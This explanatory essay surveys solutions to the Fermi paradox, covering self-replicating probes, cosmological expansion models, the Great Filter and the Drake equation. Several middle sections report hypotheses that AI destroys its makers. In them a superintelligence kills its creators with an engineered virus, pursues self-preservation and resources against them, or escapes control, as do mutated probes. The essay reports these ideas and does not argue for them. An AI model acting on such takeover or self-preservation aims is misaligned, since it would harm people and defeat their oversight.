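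This does break Hart's link between Fact A and an empty Galaxy, though a million years is short compared with the age of the Earth. If the risk of settlement were the same in every million years, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being left alone for four million years, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance for 100 million years. The Earth would therefore probably have had settlers at some point, and they would have left nothing that geologists have recognized. Schmidt and Frank's work allows for this if the colony was short-lived, but not if machines took over the planet permanently.

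The main cause of the gaps, a scarcity of good worlds, also disappears for machines, because a probe needs only raw materials and energy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues call this scarcity the "Aurora effect", after a novel in which a seemingly habitable world turns out to be unfit for settlers. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* therefore argues that the empty regions in settlement models don't apply to self-copying probes, which would search wherever there are resources. If every star system has usable rock, f is 1 and η is 2.3 for a range of only ten light-years, well above the threshold. Machines could still leave gaps if they broke down nearly as fast as they spread. But if they kept working for 100,000 years at each star and could reach a new one every 1,000 years, the formula gives 99% of systems occupied.

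### Probes that hunt probes

Another suggestion is that the probes would limit their own numbers by dismantling one another. A probe needs refined metal and working parts, and the easiest source of both may be another probe. If a copying error produced probes that no longer recognized the originals as their own kind, they might start to take the originals apart.

Forgan tested whether hunters could explain the absence of probes with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey. He simulated both populations around 500 stars in the part of the Galaxy thought most suitable for life, and let them travel between neighboring stars. Depending on the settings, their numbers rose and fell in cycles of roughly nine million years or settled at fixed levels, but the hunters did not eliminate the probes. He concluded that too many probes would remain for hunting to explain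 their absence.

The number of probes that remain depends on inputs that nobody knows. In Forgan's basic setup, the materials around each star can support 20,000 probes, and his equations imply that hunters hold the number to about 1,000. Searches of the asteroid belt could easily have missed 1,000 small, inconspicuous probes. So hunting might help hide probes that only explore, but it would not stop them from reaching us.

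The hunters would also have trouble catching up. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that hunters must stop to copy themselves, as their prey do. They start later, from one point inside the expanding region, so they can't overtake its edge in every direction.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, identified a deeper problem. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids. With *x* originals and *y* hunters, their equations are

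dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The originals copy themselves at rate α, lose members to hunters (βxy), and sometimes mutate into hunters (Bx). The hunters gain from eating originals (δxy) and break down at rate γ. They also grow from ordinary raw materials (Ay), a term Forgan's model lacks. If A is larger than γ, the hunters multiply even with nothing to hunt. They drive the originals to extinction and then spread through the Galaxy about as fast as the originals would have.

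If the mutants can eat only other probes, however, A is zero, and the population may cycle or level off instead of growing exponentially. Chen and colleagues think a safety feature could make this more likely by linking each probe's ability to gather materials to its ability to recognize its own kind, so that one error could damage both. But this would have to happen in every successful line of probes, and further mutations could undo it.

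### Launching to other galaxies

Hart's argument concerned a single galaxy. The gaps between galaxies are much larger, but a probe coasting through empty space uses no fuel, so the longer trip mainly takes more time. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy that a civilization starting from the Sun could reach.

Their answer depends mostly on the mass of the part that has to arrive and start copying. They take 30 grams, including the AI and its manipulator arms. Their main argument for so small a machine is that an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, is a solar-powered device that builds a factory for more acorns. The probe also needs a rocket to slow down at the other end, and the rocket weighs far more than its payload:

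| Rocket | Speed | Launch mass | Reachable galaxies | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes a Dyson sphere that turns a third of the Sun's light into usable energy, and launchers that waste half of that energy. It also includes spare probes. A speck of dust could destroy a probe travelling at 0.99c, so Armstrong and Sandberg assume 40 per galaxy at that speed, and two at the lower speeds.

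Building the Dyson sphere would use up the planet Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometer of solar panels, mine the planet, turn the material into collectors in orbit, and use the new energy to mine faster. If it took five years to get from mined material to a working collector, Mercury would be gone in about 31 years, with most of it mined in the last four.

Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can do all this, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their highly efficient fission rocket may be the least conservative part of the design. But the conclusion holds even with a much heavier payload. Freitas's probe had a 500-ton replicator, about 17 million times heavier. With that payload, collecting the energy would take about 750 to 11,400 years, which is still very short on the timescale of galaxies.

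Armstrong and Sandberg then reversed the calculation to estimate how many galaxies probes could have reached us from. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. The number rises to 388 million for probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light.

### A model of the whole universe

These figures count only possible starting points. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) works out how common expansions would have to be for most galaxies to have been taken over by now. Its model has three inputs: how often galaxies produce an expansion, how fast it travels, and when the first ones could have begun. The model covers any change that spreads by itself and leaves a region without observers like us, whether or not the change is visible from a distance.

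Galaxies are spread evenly through space, with *n* = 0.01 per cubic megaparsec. (A megaparsec is about 3.26 million light-years.) From the start time onward, each untouched galaxy has a constant chance per billion years, λ, of producing an expansion of its own. Kipping calls this the spawn rate. If a time T has passed since the start, the expected number of home-grown expansions per galaxy is

X_self = λT

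A galaxy that spawns an expansion also sends out a front in all directions at speed *u*. Any galaxy that the front passes is taken, and the model ignores the time needed to fill it, which is short by comparison. Since space is expanding, Kipping measures distance on a map that grows with it and matches real distances today. When the universe was a fraction *a* of its present size, a front covered map distance at a rate of u/a. A front that began at time t′ has therefore reached a map distance of

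χ(t′) = ∫ u dt/a(t), from t′ to today

Now pick any galaxy and ask how many fronts should have arrived there. The ones that began at t′ must have started within a distance χ(t′), in a sphere that holds (4π/3)nχ³ galaxies. Multiplying by λ and adding up all the possible starting times gives

X_wave = (4π/3) nλ ∫ χ(t′)³ dt′

The total, X = X_self + X_wave, is the number of times we would expect the galaxy to have been taken if one time were not enough. When independent events happen X times on average, the chance that none happens is exp(−X). So the filled fraction of the universe is

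f = 1 − exp(−X)

Half the universe is full when X reaches 0.69.

The start time is the hardest input to choose. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has five small planets, so rocky planets existed by about 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Adding the 4.5 billion years that the Earth took to produce us gives a cautious start at 7.3 billion years. Kipping thinks that some planets must have formed earlier and that evolution must sometimes go faster, and prefers 4.5 billion years. These are the conditions under which half the universe would be full today:

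| Front speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Galaxies that have ever spawned a front | Same figure in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 24 quadrillion |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| Nearly c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 quintillion |

The choice of start time changes the answer by a factor of about four. Speed matters much more, because the volume a front fills grows with the cube of its speed. Fronts that are ten times faster can be a thousand times rarer and still fill the same total volume.

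The universe also goes from nearly empty to nearly full over a fairly narrow range of spawn rates. The share of galaxies taken rises from about 7% at a tenth of the half-filling rate (X = 0.069) to 99.9% at ten times the half-filling rate (X = 6.9). Even at the higher rate, anyone who looked around would be in one of the remaining untouched galaxies, which complicates what we can infer from being in one ourselves.

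### The calculation by hand

The model is simple enough to check without a computer if we ignore the expansion of the universe. A front that began a time *s* ago has then traveled a distance *us*, and adding up the contributions from *s* = 0 to *s* = T gives

X = λT + πnλu³T⁴/3

The fourth power comes from three dimensions of space and one of time. An earlier start lets each front go farther and allows more fronts to begin.

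For Kipping's preferred start, T is 13.8 − 4.5 = 9.3 billion years. Light travels about 307 megaparsecs in a billion years, so *u* = 0.1c is 30.7 megaparsecs per billion years. The oldest front has traveled 285 megaparsecs, and a sphere of that radius holds about 970,000 galaxies. Putting in the numbers, with λ per galaxy per billion years:

X = 9.3λ + 2,260,000λ

The first term is a galaxy's risk from within, and the second is its risk from other galaxies. At this speed, the second term is about 240,000 times larger. Setting X to 0.69 gives λ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one galaxy in 350,000 over the whole period.

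The full model gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so fronts can be nearly three times rarer than in the hand calculation and still fill half the universe. The results differ because the hand calculation uses today's distances throughout, and galaxies used to be closer together. When the universe was 4.5 billion years old, distances between them were about 40% of what they are now, so a front moving at 0.1c passed galaxies about two and a half times as fast as it would today. In the full model, the oldest front has reached about 440 megaparsecs on today's map instead of 285, and has passed about 3.6 times as many galaxies. Later fronts gained less, and the average gain over all starting times is a factor of about 2.8. Expansion still slows fronts, by carrying galaxies away from them, compared with a universe where galaxies had stayed as close together as they were at 4.5 billion years.

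### Olson's earlier version

Olson had published a more elaborate model of the same kind a decade earlier. He borrowed its geometry from the physics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random and grow until they fill everything. He also assumed that a civilization's technology matures suddenly, citing the idea of an intelligence explosion. That assumption let him use one constant speed for each expansion and ignore the possibility that a more advanced latecomer retakes occupied space.

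In Olson's model, civilizations become more frequent as planets form and age, instead of appearing at a constant rate. In his standard example, fronts move at 0.5c and about one new expansion begins per billion years in every 100 cubic billion light-years, or in every 29 million galaxies in Kipping's units. About 88% of the universe would be full today. Kipping's formula with the later start would reach 88% at slightly less than half that rate. This difference is expected because Olson's civilizations were much rarer in the early period, when fronts had the most time to travel, and his fronts take another 100 million years to transform the matter they reach. Robin Hanson and colleagues later built a third model, which adds assumptions about how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve.

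The delay affects what anyone outside could see. In another of Olson's examples, probes travel at 0.94c and visible engineering follows 800 million years later. The universe would now be 98.8% full, but the engineering would be visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space.

### What could stop the machines

All these cosmological models treat a front as a smooth sphere, and percolation would undermine that assumption only if it left enormous gaps. According to *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), simulations of spread from galaxy to galaxy produce a growing sphere with a sharp edge, once it is large enough for the uneven distribution of galaxies to average out. Olson puts that scale at about 250 million light-years, and Kipping's oldest slow fronts have gone more than five times as far.

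The caution Sagan and Newman describe would lower the spawn rate in the models, but it would have to be very effective. Suppose the average galaxy has produced a thousand civilizations able to launch a front at 0.1c. Fewer than one in a billion of them can have launched one, on purpose or by accident, if the universe is to be less than half full. If such civilizations are extremely rare, no unusual restraint is necessary.

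A limit on engineering would damage the argument more, because it would apply to everyone. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away, which would take 25 million years to cross at 0.1c. At the density Kipping uses, the next galaxy is typically about eight million light-years away, or 80 million years of travel. The machine then has to restart, slow down and build a factory. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a probe able to lie inert between stars could probably do so between galaxies, but nobody has built anything that works after even a thousandth of that time. If no machine can survive the trip, fronts stop at the edge of their own galaxies. The wave term disappears, and half of all galaxies would be full only if λT were 0.69, about 700,000 times the value needed at 0.1c. Our untouched solar system would then be evidence about the Milky Way but would reveal very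 little about other galaxies.

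## Could earlier transitions have happened without our seeing them?

Several hypotheses could explain why our own Galaxy looks empty, although a limit on travel between galaxies can't. AI might destroy the civilizations that build it. Machines might spread without our noticing, turn inward instead of expanding, or lie dormant until conditions improve. Or technology might level off before any civilization can remake a planetary system.

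All of these explanations must account for exceptions. Suppose one of them holds for 99% of civilizations, so that each civilization has an independent 1% chance of doing something we would see. After 69 civilizations, the chance of at least one exception is 50%. After 300, it is 95%. An explanation that covers 99% of cases is good enough if there have been only a handful of civilizations, but in that case our seeing none of them would need little explanation.

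In an essay quoted in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that this requires a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations discover, and whose discovery leads "almost universally to existential disaster". *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) objects that no known single cause of death would strike at the same stage on virtually every inhabited planet and kill nearly everything. The closest candidate it gives is a gamma-ray burst, which could hit a species at any stage and might not wipe it out.

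A danger can also work gradually. In one example from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, half of all civilizations stop communicating every 700 years, a risk of about 0.1% a year. After 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ would still be communicating. But a civilization could leave evidence of itself much sooner. If it needed 200 years to launch its first self-copying probe, it would have an 82% chance of surviving long enough, and its probes could outlive it.

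### AI that destroys its makers

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI develops faster than the ability to settle other planets. AI is mainly a computing problem, and AI systems can help improve themselves. Settling other planets is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space, and may take centuries. A species therefore meets dangerous AI while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can kill everyone. If it lived on several, some populations might survive and learn from the failure. Garrett expects dangerous AI to come first everywhere, so that almost all technical civilizations collapse after 100 to 200 years.

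To work out how many we should expect to hear, Garrett uses the Drake equation. It estimates the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time, N, by multiplying the rate at which they arise by L, the number of years they last. The astronomical factors in the rate, such as the share of stars with planets, come to about 0.1 per year. For the chances of life, intelligence and technology together, Garrett adopts another 0.1, which he considers highly optimistic. This gives

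N ≈ 0.01 L

If civilizations emit detectable signals for only 100 to 200 years (L in the Drake equation), then only one or two in our galaxy are doing so at any given time (N). Radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time, so they would very probably have missed these signals.

This is a reasonable explanation of radio silence, but it explains the absence of lasting traces less well. As Crawford noted, those depend on how many civilizations have ever existed. At a rate of 0.01 a year, 50 million would have arisen in the Galaxy over the past five billion years. For us to have an even chance of seeing no trace of them, each could have had at most about a 1 in 72 million chance of starting something that spread across the Galaxy.

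Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilization, and only the first is likely to destroy the machines as well. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups may use it as a weapon, and its speed could turn a limited conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and computers. Later, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus, which would leave the machines running. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilizations as further support for his filter, but it supports only the version in which the machines are destroyed too.

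The Great Filter is whatever makes it improbable that lifeless matter leads to a civilization that expands visibly through space. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) settles on AI by eliminating other candidates. Bailey doubts that natural disasters are the cause, citing an estimate that they have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Climate change is slow enough for a species to respond, and nuclear weapons are hard to build and have so far not destroyed us. AI spreads more easily and is harder to control. Bailey compares it to a second intelligent species on the same planet and points to the extinction of the Neanderthals. Whatever an AI's ultimate goal, preserving itself, gathering resources and improving its own design would probably help it reach that goal, and doing so could bring it into conflict with its makers.

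But an AI that seeks resources also has a reason to leave its home planet. Bailey recognizes this and speculates that the filter may be AI that now moves through the cosmos "extinguishing any biological competitors who make themselves known". That could explain why we hear from no other species, but not why an AI seeking resources has left the planets and asteroids of our solar system unused.

The standard reply to AI as an explanation of the silence is therefore that the machines would remain, and would travel better than their makers. A simulation study, *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), expects AI to spread orders of magnitude faster than the species that built it. In most of the simulations, AI dominates the Milky Way. The study explains the silence by supposing that AI would ignore other species because it would see them as neither a threat nor a resource.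 This might explain why nobody has contacted us, but we could still see the machines' work. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues from timing that if civilizations build self-copying probes before they reach the filter, the filter can't explain why we see no probes.

Miller and Felton, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), consider civilizations that build a friendly AI to protect themselves from extinction. An AI that escaped control might have left a visible trace, so the lack of traces suggests that civilizations haven't repeatedly tried to build a friendly AI and failed. But they also suggest that earlier civilizations may have learned that such an AI was too difficult or dangerous to build, and never tried.

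The silence of the sky is evidence against the combined claim that many civilizations have built advanced AI and that such AI usually takes over and spreads. If hardly any civilizations built it before us, the sky would be silent however dangerous it was. We therefore can't infer from the silence that our own AI is safe unless we have other reasons to think many civilizations have already built it.

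One answer to the standard reply is that the AI might stop working once its makers are gone. It would have to be powerful enough to bring down a civilization but unable to run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. Such a stage is plausible, and Garrett thinks AI may need its makers until it becomes superintelligent. But for this answer to work, almost every civilization would have to collapse during this stage, because any that got through it would have machines that could maintain themselves.

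Another answer is that the AI would survive and have no use for expansion. Sergey Popov argued this in 2026, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026). As civilizations become too complex for their members to manage, they hand more of their strategic decisions to AI. If the main reasons for colonizing the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would drop the idea.

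### Machines that spread quietly

Ivliev agrees that a rational AI would have no interest in an empire, but thinks it would still want backups, because one catastrophe could destroy a civilization that lives around a single star. Let *p* be the chance of such a catastrophe in a billion years, V the value that the civilization places on its survival and knowledge, and *c* the cost of sending backups to other stars. Sending them makes sense if

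pV > c

Once a civilization has automated industry in space, *c* is so small that almost any concern for the long term is enough to justify making backups. The formula leaves out the risk that the backups themselves become dangerous, which was Sagan and Newman's worry about self-copying probes. Ivliev answers that an AI would inspect its probes, limit how much they copy themselves, and keep the power to shut them down.

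This kind of expansion needs very little energy. In Ivliev's example, a 10-kilogram probe travels at 0.01c, so its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. A square kilometer of space near the Earth's orbit receives that much energy from sunlight in about nine hours. Roughly 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, so a civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each of them in 10,000 years. Even if the launchers wasted as much energy as they delivered, the program would use an average of about three megawatts, less than many single wind turbines can generate.

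Machines that use little energy give off little heat. Ivliev's probes would hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and use little local material. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion within a few million years. Even if a billion probes each ran continuously on a megawatt, their total heat would be less than a 300-billionth of the Sun's output, far too little for any of the heat surveys to detect.

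Machines that use little energy to travel may use much more after they arrive. A civilization that wanted as much computing power as possible would collect starlight, and we might see the waste heat. Physics allows a civilization to expand without our detecting it, but whether its machines stay hard to detect depends on their goals. For all such expansion to go unseen, every civilization's probes would have to keep their energy use low for millions of years, including any probes that mutate or escape control.

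Ivliev thinks that even quiet probes should have reached us by now, so he doesn't rely on quietness to explain the silence. He also finds it implausible that every old civilization either refused to send probes or hid them perfectly. He mainly concludes that no old civilization within reach of us ever developed this kind of industry. He counts the absence of alien objects in the solar system as evidence, but this evidence is weak at present because searches could easily have missed a 10-kilogram probe.

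### Civilizations that turn inward

Ćirković describes a "transcendence hypothesis", in which advanced civilizations turn into something we wouldn't recognize as a civilization, rather than destroying themselves or spreading. He traces the idea to Tsiolkovsky. The futurist John Smart proposed a version in his 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis*, in which a universal process guides all sufficiently advanced civilizations into "inner space".

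In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) compares the process to the development of an embryo. Identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages, and he thinks civilizations do too. He argues that intelligence moves into ever smaller and denser systems with richer inner lives, which come to resemble black holes at the physical limit. His evidence is that the most complex networks in our history have always moved toward smaller scales. He also mentions speculation that civilizations in this black-hole-like state could connect with one another instantly.

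If Smart is right, no civilization chooses whether to turn inward, so none can opt out. But development can fail, and Smart himself points out that failures are far more common in embryos than in adults. Even a small share of civilizations that failed to turn inward could fill the Galaxy. We also have only our own history to go on, and in it computers have become smaller while rockets have become larger and satellites more numerous.

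Ivliev also objects that a civilization could turn inward and still send out backups. It might devote nearly all its resources to dense computers at home and a tiny fraction to probes. It would send none only if it valued more computing at home above even the first backup. That would be true only if no local catastrophe could happen, or if the civilization placed no value on its long-term survival. Some civilizations might meet one of these conditions, but the transcension hypothesis requires that all of them do.

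### Civilizations that wait

To aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer, as some animals do. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that older civilizations have already expanded, taken control of the matter they want, and gone dormant until the universe is colder. Their reason comes from Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

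E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is a constant of nature. A computer can avoid most erasures by making its steps reversible, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about three degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the same energy will be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. By this estimate, the Earth's mass converted to energy could power more computation in the far future than the whole observable universe could today.

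Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that "it only takes one unusual civilization" to break such an explanation. They reply that a dormant civilization would want to protect its property, so it would leave machines on guard to stop others from wasting matter, perhaps by banning self-copying probes. The explanation would then require only that we live inside the territory of one old civilization that enforces the rule, whatever civilizations elsewhere do.

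A civilization that wanted to save matter might still leave signs. It might prevent the heaviest stars from forming, because they collapse into black holes, and we would notice a shortage of bright blue stars. It would have little reason to save starlight, since a star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. A civilization that valued dark matter would also want to stop galaxies from colliding, and moving one out of the way over a billion years would release about as much light as 500 trillion Suns. Nobody has seen anything like this, which Sandberg and colleagues take as evidence against dormant civilizations that care about every kind of mass and energy.

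The physics has a more basic problem, which Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, set out. To erase a bit, a computer has to move some disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Landauer's formula gives the energy cost of moving it into surroundings at temperature T. But the computer can also use nearby matter that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. For example, heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine that moves entropy out of the computer's memory and into the cold object. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits that the computer can erase is

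(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two objects at the start and S_max is the entropy they have when their temperatures are equal. The temperature of space doesn't appear in the formula, so the computer gains nothing by waiting.

The universe today is full of hot stars, cold planets and other matter far from equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization would have a reason to expand until it had taken control of all the matter within reach and brought it to equilibrium, and only then would it have a reason to wait. Even inert matter would be useful, because a civilization could build containers from it to trap some of the background radiation before the radiation cools.

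The reply uses a simplified model and warns that a fuller treatment of the expanding universe might undermine both sides' conclusions. Still, it removes the main reason for a civilization to be dormant now. It also makes the silence harder to explain, since a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would already be taking over matter.

### Technology that levels off

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, looks for the least exotic explanation of the silence and calls it "mundanity". Its premises are that technology reaches a limit, after which nothing comparable to the harnessing of electricity happens again, and that a modest number of civilizations in the Galaxy are at about that limit now. Corbet suggests about 100,000, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale between one and the roughly ten billion stars that are not red dwarfs.

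Corbet cites three signs that progress may already be slowing: papers and patents have become less disruptive, computer chips improve more slowly than they used to, and energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. Corbet also thought that AI was still far from general intelligence and that a singularity, if one happened, would affect the virtual world much more than the physical one. AI progress in 2026 has weakened this part of the case. The point about energy is stronger, since a civilization with a stable population may never need anything like a Dyson sphere.

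A limit set by physics would apply to every civilization, but Corbet's limit would still let probes reach the nearest stars with technology close to ours. Corbet therefore also proposes that civilizations stop exploring because they fear that self-copying probes will turn dangerous and because they get bored when everyone they meet is much like themselves. In one example, a civilization whose probes advance at 0.001c gives up after meeting 100 others, which takes about 1.9 million years. By then it has explored around 0.1% of the Galaxy.

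With these numbers, probes would probably have come here. If 100,000 civilizations each explored 0.1% of the Galaxy, the average star would lie inside the regions explored by 100 of them. Even if civilizations that received a visit never launched probes of their own, about a thousand explorers could cover the Galaxy. This matters because Corbet says that finding an alien artifact in the solar system would disprove the hypothesis. For probes not to have come here, civilizations would usually have to detect one another's stray radio signals first and decide that there was no need to send probes.

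Corbet recognizes that the weakest part of the argument may be that every civilization must give up on self-copying probes. Boredom and fear, unlike physical limits, could vary between species. If there were 100,000 civilizations, each could have at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of being an exception for us to have at least an even chance of seeing none.

### Would our own time be ordinary?

On Corbet's hypothesis, we would be ordinary, because thousands of civilizations would be at or near our level and none would ever remake the Galaxy. Corbet sees this as an advantage, and rejects the idea that we are alone partly because it would make us extraordinary. But someone who doubts that 100,000 civilizations would all behave alike may prefer to give up the assumption that we are ordinary.

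Our time would also be ordinary if civilizations always turned inward. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI The Transcension Hypothesis* notes that the hypothesis accepts that new life has arisen at a steady rate throughout the universe's history, so we would be neither rare nor early. Our time wouldn't be pivotal either, because the outcome of this normal stage of development wouldn't depend on us.

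If AI destroys nearly every civilization, we are again one of many, but our time could still be pivotal for us. Garrett hopes that regulation and settlements on other planets can help humanity survive. If we did, we would find a largely empty Galaxy, and a great deal would have depended on the few decades in which we avoided disaster. But a filter that explained the silence by stopping all but one in 72 million civilizations would very probably stop us too.

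If a dormant civilization already controlled the Galaxy, we would have much less to decide, though a transition on Earth could still transform our lives. Sandberg and colleagues note that if such a civilization allows younger ones to arise, it must eventually limit their technology or bring them into its own system.

Ivliev's main conclusion implies that our time is unusual. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from automated industry that could sustain itself in space and send probes to other stars. If no older civilization within reach ever got that far, we may be among the first in our part of the Galaxy to do so. Ivliev would then have to explain why none of them reached that stage before us, rather than why they all stayed hidden.

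## Was an empty sky surprising in the first place?

An empty sky needs an explanation only if we had good reason to expect other civilizations. That depends on how often planets produce civilizations that spread, which we have to judge from a single planet, our own.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, worked backward from the silence. He listed nine steps from dead matter to an expansion that others could see:

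1. The right kind of star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. A civilization at our present stage
9. Expansion through space

The chance that a given star leads to an expansion is the product of the chances at each step. Hanson counts about a billion trillion stars (10²¹) in the universe we can see, and argues that none has led to an expansion. If the chance per star were 1 in 10²⁰, we would expect about ten expansions, and the chance of none would be only 1 in 22,000. So the chance per star is probably smaller than that, and Hanson calls whatever makes it so small the Great Filter.

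No single step has to be that hard. Hanson suggests there may be about eleven obstacles, including the need for a suitable planet and the risk that a civilization like ours destroys itself. If the chance of passing each were 1 in 100, the chance of passing them all would be 1 in 10²², which is small enough to make an empty sky unsurprising.

Biologists had plausible accounts of each step up to ours, and technological optimists had a plausible account of how our descendants would colonize space. Hanson pointed out that they can't all be right. If the sky is empty, then the easier it was to reach our stage, the harder it must be to go further. If one star in a million gets through the first eight steps, about 10¹⁵ civilizations have reached our stage and practically none went further, so our own prospects are terrible. If only one star in 10²¹ gets through them, we would expect about one civilization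 like ours, and the empty sky is no reason to worry about its future.

Hanson thinks most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he thinks we understand least. He finds it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million civilizations at our stage avoids destroying itself. Even that survival rate would account for only six of the 21 factors of ten.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

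In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that Mars never had life. If life began independently on two planets of the same star, it must begin easily, and the improbable step that explains the empty sky must come later. Fossils of microbes would rule out the first few steps as the improbable one, and fossils of multicellular life would rule out more. A skeleton like a vertebrate's, which Bostrom says would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover," would leave very little in our past that could explain the empty sky.

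The argument requires the Martian life to have begun independently of ours. Hanson notes that if life began on one planet and spread to the other, we would learn little about how easily it begins. He adds that a radio signal from another civilization would be bad news because it would mean that civilizations at our stage are common, and that the closer the source, the worse the news would be.

A dead Mars would be much weaker evidence than a living one. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) points out that a lifeless solar system would raise our confidence that the filter is at or near the origin of life. But if life began on one in ten planets like Mars, we would still have a 90% chance of finding Mars dead. Bostrom concedes that there could be a very improbable step behind us and another ahead.

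Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested the argument with Bayes' theorem. They split the filter into three probabilities: *r*, that a suitable planet develops simple life; *s*, that simple life leads to a civilization like ours; and *q*, that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. With *N* suitable planets, the silence suggests that *Nrsq* is at most about 1. If *r*, *s* and *q* are independent, finding simple life elsewhere makes a large *r* more likely, which lowers the expected value of *q*, as Hanson and Bostrom say. This holds whether the initial belief is spread evenly over values from 0 to 1 or over orders of magnitude.

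The result reverses if the three chances rise and fall together, for example because complexity is generally likely or unlikely to arise in our universe. In the extreme case, where all three are equal, finding life raises the expected value of *q*. But *q* remains very small even after this improvement. With 10²² planets and belief spread over orders of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it rises from about 1 in 5 billion to about 1 in 40 million.

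### How averages mislead

Hanson and Bostrom find the silence surprising and think some hidden difficulty must explain it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) reply in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that much of the surprise comes from mishandling uncertainty. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying together a best guess for each factor, which treats each guess as if it were certain.

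The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *SSC Journal Club*, illustrates the mistake with a coin. God flips it and makes ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but seeing none should not be surprising. If God instead rolls a ten-sided die and makes ten billion civilizations on only one face, the average is one billion, but the chance of an empty sky is 90%.

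Sandberg and colleagues show that the same thing happens when several uncertain factors multiply. In their example, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, that chance is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average expected number of civilizations is still 100, because a few draws give very large numbers, but half the draws give fewer than about nine.

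For real civilizations, they use the Drake equation, with the rate at which civilizations arise split into six factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy, range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. Sandberg and colleagues split these estimates into their factors and recombined the factors at random, taking the rate of star formation from one author, the chance of life from another, and so on. The average was 53 million civilizations. But N was below 1 in 30% of the combinations, and below 10⁻¹⁰ in 10% of them, which would probably mean we are alone in the observable universe. So even these mostly optimistic estimates leave a fair chance that nobody else is in the Galaxy.

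### The distributions they used

The researchers then chose their own ranges. All but one are log-uniform, meaning that each factor of ten within the range is equally likely.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | Stars formed in the Galaxy per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of habitable planets where life arises | Described below |
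| f_i | Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

For the origin of life they use

f_l = 1 − exp(−λVt)

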